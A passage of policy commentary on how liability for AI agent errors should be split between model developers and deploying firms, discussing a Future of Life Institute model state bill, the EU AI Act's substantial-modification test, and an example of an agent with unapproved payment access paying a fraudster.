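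If the model's developer had to cover the loss whenever a customer gave an agent careless permissions, customers would have less reason to be careful. A court could reduce this problem by letting the developer recover part of the money from a negligent customer. But according to the Future of Life Institute, developers use their contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that have little ability to test or fix the underlying model.

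The Future of Life Institute has also written a model state bill that addresses both problems. It would treat frontier developers as manufacturers unless a third party had substantially altered the model, and would authorise joint and several liability along the supply chain, so that a victim could recover the full amount from any company found liable. The exception resembles Article 25 of the EU AI Act and would cause the same arguments about which changes are substantial. Connecting a model to a company's bank account may be the most dangerous change anyone makes, but it does not alter the model.

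A deployer's liability should probably depend on the access it gives an agent as well as on any changes to the software. A firm that lets an agent make payments without approval creates a risk that the developer may never learn about. If the agent then pays a fraudster with a client's money, the client should be able to recover the money from the firm without first finding out whether the model, the payment tool or the firm's settings caused the error. The firm is better placed than the client to investigate, insure itself and claim against its suppliers.
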